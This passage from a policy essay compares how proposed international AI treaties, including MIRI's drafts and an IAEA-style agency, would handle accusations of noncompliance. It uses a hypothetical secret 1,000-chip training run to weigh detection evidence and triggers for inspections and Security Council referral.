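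This is a duty, whereas the BWC and ENMOD only give states a right to complain. But it seems aimed more at companies and rogue developers than at governments. (A state laboratory might count as a "group", but the draft leaves this open.) Another article requires parties to report suspected noncompliance without naming a recipient, although it also sets up a hotline between national leaders. Parties must settle disagreements about the treaty through negotiation or other peaceful means, as the UN Charter already requires. The draft does not name anyone to decide whether a party has broken the treaty.

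Miotti and Wasil left most of these questions for later negotiations, in which the parties would create a verification agency and agree on how independent evaluators could investigate inside their borders. The treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications, so it could bind the United States and China before any agency existed. The only body named to receive a report would then be the UN Security Council, where both have a veto.

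Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which public AI safety institutes would test models trained above a compute threshold. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, states would have to pause the model's development. The institutes' findings would be about models rather than governments, and the proposal does not specify who could accuse a state that refused to pause a model or hid one. It allows for challenge inspections and suggests that an international institution might carry them out to reduce suspicion between states, but does not specify who could request one.

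The review also says that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so other governments would have to accept, for example, an American institute's verdict on an American model. China had no official national institute when the review appeared, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

One older proposal in the review largely avoids the need for accusations. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an international organization that would certify states' compliance with agreed standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A state without a certificate would lose business even if nobody brought a case against it.

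### An agency governed by fifteen states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants no one to develop superintelligence until it is safe, has produced two drafts with much fuller procedures. Both ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that many models had passed by 2025. Both also require governments to bring any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into monitored facilities. The drafts differ mainly in who is in charge.

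*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version If Anyone Builds It published online, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Its 15-member Executive Council would follow the Security Council's makeup, with the same five permanent members plus ten elected states, but no veto. Each member would have one vote, and most decisions would need a simple majority.

Any party could raise a concern about another, but would have to inform the agency's director-general and the Executive Council at the same time. The accused party would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days, half the time the CWC allows, to explain itself. If the explanation didn't settle the matter, the accuser could ask the Executive Council to step in and could request a challenge inspection.

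Under the draft, the agency's own staff could also start a procedure without a complaint. One of the agency's divisions would collect intelligence from governments and reports from whistleblowers, whom the parties would have to protect from retaliation and offer asylum. The Executive Council could order an inspection based on that division's analysis.

An inspection would need the support of eight members, a majority of the Executive Council. The draft cites the CWC as its model but reverses that treaty's default of letting inspections go ahead. An abstention would therefore help the accused, as it does under the nuclear test-ban treaty. No permanent member could block an inspection alone. If the Security Council had used this rule, Russia's 2022 proposal on Ukraine's laboratories would still have failed, with two votes in favor, but the renewal of the Iran sanctions panel in September 2026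 would have passed, with 11.

The accused state would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours, and could face at most 20 inspections a year. The weak point is the choice of inspectors, because both the accused state and the state that called for the inspection must approve the team, which could cause delay. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent some of that delay. But the draft does not specify who would approve the team in place of an accusing state if the agency's own analysis had led to the inspection.

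The Executive Council would also decide whether a state had broken the treaty. The articles on voting and disputes don't bar the accuser or the accused from taking part. After finding a violation, the council could require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

Two other provisions would make violations easier to establish. If the agency determined that a declared training run broke the treaty, it would have to give every party enough information to judge for itself, so the evidence would reach governments even if the Executive Council did nothing. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove the work's purpose, which is one of the hardest things to prove under the BWC.

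### The version run by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps much of this text but puts the United States and China in charge. They would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would act by consensus, and they could add others. A Coalition Technical Body would replace the agency, and either country could veto its decisions.

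Any party could still raise a concern, with the same deadlines, and request a challenge inspection. But the inspection would need consensus on the Executive Council, whose only members are the United States and China, so either could refuse an inspection on its own territory. A finding that either had broken the agreement would apparently need consensus too, so the accused country could block it. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". It might be neutral in a dispute between two smaller countries, but not in one between the United States and China.

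Requiring both countries to agree can work against a suspected country as well as protect it. According to MIRI, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site under the agreement, so either country could stop a declared run it distrusted. But neither could use the inspection procedure to look for work the other was hiding.

Each country would use its own intelligence services to look for hidden work. The main reason is distrust. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and believe that both would insist on reaching their own conclusions. Separate efforts would also provide some redundancy and leave existing intelligence gathering unchanged. Giving an international body an intelligence service good enough to reassure everyone would be unprecedented, and probably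 unnecessary, since states have strong reasons of their own to watch for superintelligence.

These are good reasons, but the arrangement brings back the main problem with state-supplied intelligence, because each government would judge its rival on evidence it had gathered itself. The Technical Body is also poorly placed to check that evidence, because it would have to pass all relevant information, unfiltered, to both governments. Read literally, this rule means that if the United States told the body about a secret Chinese data center, China would get the report. Other rules protect whistleblowers' identities, but a government would still have good reason to withhold its best intelligence. The online version has no such sharing rule.

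Scher and colleagues cite the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia as precedents for this arrangement. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the two countries inspected each other and discussed problems in a joint commission that decided by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how this broke down. The commission last met in October 2021, Russia halted inspections in August 2022, and the United States formally accused Russia of noncompliance in January 2023. Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. The two countries had settled disputes under an earlier treaty, START I, through diplomacy and a similar commission, so the method can work, but only while both governments are willing to use it.

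### Protective actions and the Security Council

Article XII of both MIRI drafts goes much further than any complaint clause. It lets any party act against a state, whether or not that state has joined the treaty, if there is "credible evidence" that the state is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits or is about to. The permitted measures include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and the party taking them must publish its reasons and say when it will stop. The Executive Council reviews the action after it has begun.

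The state that wants to act judges the evidence itself, and no one else has to find a violation first. The most drastic response therefore has some of the easiest conditions to meet. In the US-China version, the later review would also require agreement between the two governments, one of which might have carried out the attack.

MIRI argues that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that it is better to set rules for this openly. The deadlines for answering accusations are meant to be short enough that governments can wait for a ruling. Both drafts also assume that an escape from the limits "cannot be allowed to happen even once", in which case waiting for proof could be fatal.

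But Colin Powell would have said in 2003 that his evidence of Iraqi weapons was credible, and it turned out to be wrong. Both drafts also cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but the IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after them. An attack on a data center might similarly leave inspectors unable to account for its chips.

The Security Council has only a marginal role in both drafts. Before taking protective actions, states should normally try milder steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The commentary adds that the Executive Council's recommendations could go to the UN, as they can under the CWC. The IAEA's Statute requires the agency to report a violation, but neither draft has a similar article.

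Leaving the Security Council out makes little difference in a case against the United States or China, since either would veto action against itself. It could matter more in a case against a country outside the treaty, because the Council's sanctions would still bind that country.

The table compares the four drafts.

| Draft | Who may allege a violation | Who can order an inspection | Who finds that a state broke the treaty | Role of the Security Council |
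|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Any party | Left to later negotiations | Not stated | Receives reports about suspected developers |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; institutes judge models | None stated |
| MIRI, online version | Any party; the agency can also start a case | Majority of a 15-member council | The same council | Optional appeals; possible escalation |
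| MIRI, US-China version | Any party; the Technical Body can also start a case | The United States and China, by consensus | The United States and China, by consensus | Optional appeals; possible escalation |

### Proposals from 2026

Later proposals focus more on other parts of an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is mainly about how such an agreement should end, but it describes two responses to violations that others have suggested. One is the usual sanctions and escalation to the Security Council. The other is for states to hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt a rival's development by withholding its key.

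With keys that could shut down a rival's data centers, a state could act very quickly, without making a complaint or waiting for a finding, and no veto could stop it. But a government could also shut down an innocent rival's data centers because of a mistaken or pretended suspicion. Finke assumes that the keys will not be available, in which case states would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

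Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that it is possible to constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Audits would give an accuser better evidence than most states have had under the BWC, but a treaty would still have to give someone the right to act on that evidence.

### The debate over an IAEA for AI

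Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others have pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. To examine this idea, Wasil, who had co-written the compute cap treaty a year earlier, studied in 2024 how the IAEA and the OPCW handled violations. He concluded that such agencies are good at supplying credible facts, but that enforcement depends on powerful states.

The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran at first kept to the deal's limits, as the IAEA confirmed, but later began to exceed them. Good inspections could not preserve the deal after a major power withdrew its support. Because Syria had used chemical weapons, the OPCW's members suspended some of its rights in 2021, but Russia protected it from stronger measures in the Security Council.

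Wasil and colleagues conclude that the designers of an AI agency must decide what it can do on its own and what to leave to the Security Council or individual states. The Council has not acted since Iran's referral in September 2026, which supports their argument.

The case for copying the IAEA is strongest on verification. AI chips, like uranium, are physical things that inspectors can count, and they come from very few suppliers. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Findings from an international staff are harder to dismiss than those from a rival's intelligence service. Reserved seats for the most advanced countries, like those on the IAEA's Board, might reassure the United States and China. The IAEA also helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully, which gives countries without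 nuclear weapons a reason to join. An AI agency could offer similar help with safe applications.

One objection is that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons after seeing them used, whereas experts still disagree, as Wasil points out, about whether and when advanced AI would threaten global security.

AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, the computation needed to build a banned system would fall by about three quarters in the fifteen months the IAEA's Board took to refer Iran. MIRI's drafts try to stop this by restricting research into better algorithms, but a small group with ordinary computers might be able to do it in secret.

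The IAEA's record is also a poor guide to how an agency would treat a great power, and the United States and China would be the first two states anyone would want to check under an AI treaty.

Much of the disagreement stems from different views of how many violations the world could survive. Wasil does not expect constant compliance, but he thinks an agreement would be worthwhile if it gave researchers 10, 30 or 50 years to learn how to build advanced AI safely. An agency like the IAEA could be enough for that, even if governments sometimes ignored its findings. MIRI wrote its drafts on the assumption that a single successful violation could kill everyone. If that is right, an AI agency would have to reach its findings much faster than the IAEA does, and governments could not safely wait for the Security Council.

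## Who should start noncompliance proceedings under an AI treaty

Who should start proceedings depends partly on how long a violation takes and which parts of it outsiders could see. The violation described here is invented, but its numbers are realistic.

### A hypothetical secret training run

Suppose a country joins an AI treaty and then secretly trains a model with just over 10^24 operations, the threshold at which both MIRI drafts ban training. It puts 1,000 H100-class chips in an ordinary-looking building. Each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40 percent of its rated speed.

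1,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^17 operations a second

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 1,000 chips and their servers would draw 1.3 megawatts, or roughly 1.4 with cooling. The 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which many governments and companies could afford.

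A skilled team could finish sooner. Scher and colleagues estimate 11.7 days with the same number of chips, assuming lower-precision arithmetic and chips running at half their rated speed.

The treaty's limit matters more than the team's skill. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would regulate or ban training above limits ranging from 10^21 to more than 10^25 operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two proposals that would ban it only above 10^27. These 1,000 chips would need 79 years to reach 10^27. To reach it in one year, a country would need about 79,000 chips and 110 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from satellites. A lower limit would prevent more models from being trained, but violations would be much harder to detect.

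A run also does not break the ban until its total passes 10^24 operations, on day 29. Inspectors who arrived on day 20 would find that the chips had done about 7 × 10^23, still below the limit. But the country would have broken two supporting rules long before. The US-China version of the MIRI draft requires governments to report any run above 10^22 operations, a total these chips reach in about seven hours, and to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Proceedings can start in time only if an unreported run or an undeclared cluster is enough to justify them.

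### What outsiders could see

| Evidence | Who would have it | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | The agency and chip sellers | That 1,000 chips are missing | Where they are and what they are doing |
| Satellite images and electricity bills | Governments, companies and utilities | Cooling equipment and a steady load | Whether the building contains AI chips |
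| A power meter at the site | The agency, if it has access | A rhythm typical of training | How large the run is |
| Network data | The operator, or an agency with access | That the chips are working together | What they are working on |
| A whistleblower | The agency or a government | The location, size and purpose | Whether the person is right |
| Intercepted messages | One government | Who ordered the chips, and why | Whether anyone else should believe it |

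Chip records look like the best place to start because so few companies make the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, but that would still leave around a million unaccounted for, and the hypothetical site needs only about 1,000.

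Records can also be out of date. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report that smugglers supplied the Chinese company DeepSeek with chips from data centers in countries where Nvidia may legally sell them. The chips reportedly passed inspection there before somebody dismantled the installations and shipped the chips to China. Under the US-China draft, governments would update their chip registers every 90 days, so a 29-day run could start and finish between two updates. The draft also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips, but a violator would not give that notice.

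From outside, a one-megawatt data center looks much like a hospital, a hotel or a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten say that sites drawing ten megawatts or more usually have large cooling plants, which are conspicuous on a small building, while one-megawatt sites can use ordinary air-cooled chillers. One open-source program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site above ten megawatts in its sample but missed all four below, though four is a small sample and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Much of the public satellite work has focused on very large sites such as xAI's Colossus, one of the two in FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

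A country might also try to hide chips on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect an underwater data center, and that it is unclear whether one could be large enough to train the most advanced models.

Electricity use gives better evidence once someone can meter the building's supply. During training, chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that a meter outside the operator's control could detect the cycle, and that hiding it well was expensive. Other machines with a similar cycle can set off false alarms, and nobody has yet tested the method on measurements from a large data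 center. The method would help most at a site the agency already knows about, such as a declared data center whose operator claims only to be running existing models.

Network data has the same limitation. The heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building, and the operator can cut the outside connection altogether. Splitting the run among ten buildings would reduce each building's power draw to about 140 kilowatts, but the buildings would then have to exchange data, which an eavesdropper might notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) warns that training across many small clusters is becoming more successful, which makes inspections for hidden clusters harder.

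Insiders are the remaining source of evidence. An insider could reveal the address and purpose of the run, which no satellite can. Wasil notes that Iranian whistleblowers revealed their country's secret nuclear programme before inspectors investigated it. But a site with 1,000 chips needs few staff, so few people could report it, and those who do could be wrong or, like the Iraqi defector Curveball, lying.

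Supporters of Plan A, a proposed US-China deal, doubt that a site this small matters. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan, they estimate that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centers that governments could declare, and they argue that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. The remaining 1 percent would still be roughly 200,000 chips, enough for 200 sites like this one. Whether that is dangerous depends on the treaty, because a secret project would have to catch up with open ones if they continued under supervision, but would have no open projects to catch up with under a complete halt like MIRI's.

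### How many false alarms to expect

If an AI treaty allowed accusations based on a suspicious signal alone, most accusations would be false. Suppose an agency screens 10,000 buildings that each draw a steady one megawatt, and one of them contains a hidden cluster of AI chips. If the agency's test detects 95 percent of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 1 percent of other buildings, it will flag about 100 buildings without a cluster and probably the one with it. A flagged building would therefore have only about a 1 percent chance of containing the cluster.

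A second test of the same quality would leave about one building wrongly suspected, and a building flagged by both tests would be roughly as likely as not to contain a real violation. But this works only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite images and electricity records independent, which seems too optimistic here, because a refrigerated warehouse has both visible chillers and a steady electrical load. A gap in the chip records would be a better second test, since warehouses don't buy AI chips.

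### The case as a state complaint

If a rival government intercepts messages about the building on day 8, it will have the best lead of anyone and 21 days to use it.

If the rival publishes the messages, the suspect will work out how the rival got them and shut off the source. If the rival complains without publishing them, other governments will see only an accusation about a building that might be a cold store. Either way, the complaint warns the suspect, which could then remove the chips. At eight chips to a server, the site has only 125 servers, and a few trucks could take them away overnight.

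Something similar has already happened outside any treaty. In February 2026 a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars companies from selling to China. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official said the chips were probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek was expected to remove technical signs of their use, but would not say how the government knew. DeepSeek did not respond, and the Chinese embassy objected to politicizing technology. The accusation may well be true, but a foreign government would have had to accept it without seeing the evidence.

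The Security Council is also too slow. It voted only nine days after Russia's 2022 complaint about laboratories in Ukraine, but the commission Russia proposed would have reported 37 days after the complaint, which is longer than the 29 days the secret training run takes.

### The case as an agency referral

Suppose the rival gives an international agency the address in confidence and keeps the messages to itself. The agency checks its register and finds no declared chips at that address. It looks for a company that bought about 1,000 chips and can't show where they are. It also buys old satellite images to see when the chillers appeared. It can do all this without alerting the suspect.

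The agency then asks to inspect the site. Scher and colleagues point out that anyone inside a data center can immediately recognize it as one. Inspectors would need longer to find out what the chips had been computing, but the undeclared cluster would already be a violation. The agency would then have its own evidence and would no longer need the rival's messages.

Without chip records, the agency's only evidence of an undeclared data center would be an address and a picture of cooling equipment. Without a right to enter undeclared sites, it could only ask the government for an explanation. An AI agency with neither the records nor the right of entry would be weaker than the IAEA was at Yongbyon in 1993, when inspectors had samples that contradicted North Korea's account.

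An AI agency would also have less time to find evidence than nuclear inspectors do. Inspectors found uranium particles in Iran years after the work that left them there, but a training run leaves no such residue. The operator can copy the finished model onto a few disks, wipe the logs and put the chips to legal use. Chips that keep tamper-proof records could preserve evidence of a run. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that outsiders could use such records to check claims about what happened during training. But in late 2025 Scher and colleagues expected secure versions of such mechanisms to take two to five more years to develop, and chips already in circulation would need retrofitting.

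### Six possible triggers

Koopmanschap and Barten cover detection but not what should trigger a response. The table compares six possible triggers. A state's request only opens an inquiry, while the other five can send a case to the Security Council, so a treaty could combine several triggers.

| Trigger | Evidence | Politicization | Disuse | False accusations | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
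| Any state complains | Nobody checks it first | High | Likely | No screening | Poor |
| The secretariat acts alone | Good, with access | Low at first, but governments may press the staff | Possible | Few | Good |
| A board majority votes | Good, if inspectors report first | High | Long delays likely | Few | Fair, since every member sees the file |
| A state's request starts an agency inquiry | Good, with access | Moderate | Less likely if confidential | Staff screen them | Good |
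| Automatic referral when a state refuses access | Narrow but clear | Low | Unlikely | Some, if innocent states have secrets to protect | Good |
| Referral unless a supermajority blocks it | As good as the report behind it | Moderate | Unlikely | More get through | Fair |

States would probably use a right to complain even less often for AI than for other weapons. A secret model endangers every country, so each can hope that another will take the risk of complaining.

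The secretariat could act within days, and its staff gain nothing by waiting for somebody else. But governments that couldn't outvote the staff would put pressure on them. In the US-China version of MIRI's draft, the two countries appoint the director-general, can recall them, and pay the whole regular budget, so a director-general who accused either country would be accusing an employer. The online version of *If Anyone Builds It* has a safer arrangement, in which all the parties pay and a recall takes a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council.

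A referral backed by a board majority has more authority but takes longer. In the fifteen months between the IAEA Board's finding against Iran in June 2025 and its referral of the case in September 2026, these 1,000 chips could have completed fifteen secret runs. A minority could also delay an AI board. The online draft requires two thirds of its council to be present, so six of the fifteen members could prevent a vote on an inspection by staying away.

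A confidential request to the agency makes the best use of what the rival knows. Nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, but that seems to be because governments feared a public inspection that found nothing. A private check of chip records that finds nothing embarrasses nobody, and governments already give the IAEA information on similar terms. A hostile state might still send in false leads to get inspectors into a competitor's data center, where they could see valuable trade secrets. The agency's staff should therefore do all the checks they can from their desks before they ask to visit.

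If refusing access leads to automatic referral, the case depends on whether the inspectors got in, which is easier to establish than what the building contains. It doesn't involve the intercepted messages. But if the board has to approve each request for access, that vote becomes political, so the secretariat needs the power to make the request itself. An innocent government could have good reasons to refuse, for example if the building is a military laboratory, and should have another way to clear itself. A power meter on the supply cable might be enough in some cases, because it could show whether the chips were being used for training without anyone seeing inside.

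If inspectors gain access and find the chips, the case could go to the Security Council unless a supermajority of the agency's board votes to block it. On a 15-member board with a three-quarters rule, blocking would take 12 votes, so any four members could let the referral through by declining to block it. The board could still stop an obvious mistake by the staff. This rule should apply only to reports from the agency's own inspectors, because it would let weak complaints from states through too easily.

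The last three triggers in the table work well together, and no state has to accuse another in public. The rival passes its lead to the staff on day 8, and they check their records and then ask for access a few days later. By day 15 the suspect has either let them in or refused, and about two weeks of the run remain.

### When the suspect is the United States or China

All of this is much harder if the building is in the United States or China, which Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy calls the "two major AI powers". Both would probably insist on seats on any board, and either could veto Security Council action against itself.

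Changing the trigger can't remove that veto, but it can stop the suspected country from blocking the earlier steps. Negotiators could reverse the consensus rule in the US-China draft, so that a requested inspection goes ahead unless both countries agree to cancel it. Either country could request inspections to harass the other, but the draft already limits them to 20 a year in each country.

They might not accept this, because each would be opening its most valuable data centers, and perhaps some military ones, to inspections that its main rival wanted. But each would get the same right in return, so they might agree if they were worried enough about each other. If each suspects the other of hiding chips, as Scher and colleagues expect, giving both a veto over inspections would protect their secrets but leave them unable to check for hidden chips, which they fear most.

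If a government still refused, no one could force it to let anyone in. But the other power would learn from a refusal or a finding of noncompliance that its restraint was no longer mutual, and it could prepare or leave the treaty. That response would be a serious penalty but also a dangerous one, because it could restart the race that the treaty was meant to stop.

Countries that supply the chip industry could also respond without going through the Security Council. The Netherlands and Taiwan are home to companies that almost every maker of advanced chips depends on, and two of the three firms that make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips are South Korean. Their governments would find it easier to justify stopping shipments if an international staff had found the violation. Stopping shipments would not help much against the United States, because all three depend on it for their security.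 It might work better against China, although Huawei and others make AI chips there. In either case it would take effect slowly, because a country can train a model on the chips it already has.

The veto matters less if the suspect is a country other than the United States or China, which is quite likely for a project that needs only $31 million of chips. Both would have reasons to stop a third country from secretly building advanced AI, and the Council could impose sanctions if the other permanent members agreed. An agency referral would be useful because China is unlikely to act on American intelligence alone, or the United States on Chinese intelligence. A permanent member might still protect the suspect, as Russia and China did when they blocked new measures against North Korea.

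### Should states keep a right to complain?

The best argument for a complaint clause is that the agency might fail. The United States and China could cut its funding or appoint a timid director-general, or enough board members could stay away to prevent a vote. A government with good evidence of a violation would then have no way to use it within the treaty. Both MIRI drafts let a state attack a data center on "credible evidence", and a government would have more reason to attack if the agency would not hear its case. A complaint would at least make it present that case to other governments first. The threat of a complaint might also make the agency act faster, because its staff would look foolish if a state publicly proved a violation they had declined to investigate.

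The best argument against a state complaint clause is that states can already go to the Council under Article 35 of the UN Charter, so the clause would add little except the treaty's endorsement of an unchecked accusation. That endorsement could be dangerous, because Colin Powell's case against Iraq convinced his own government, and an AI treaty might permit such a government to strike within weeks. The clause would also tempt governments to save their best intelligence for a public accusation instead of giving it to the agency while the chips were still running.

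The case against state complaints is stronger than the case for them unless the agency stops working. A treaty could therefore require a state to give its lead to the agency and wait seven days before complaining. The state could complain at once if the suspect refused access, and the agency would have to attach whatever it had found to the complaint. In the hypothetical, the rival could still complain on day 15, when the run is only half finished. The treaty should also say that a complaint does not by itself justify an attack. A government convinced it was in mortal danger might ignore that rule, but its allies would have a reason to ask what the inspectors had found.
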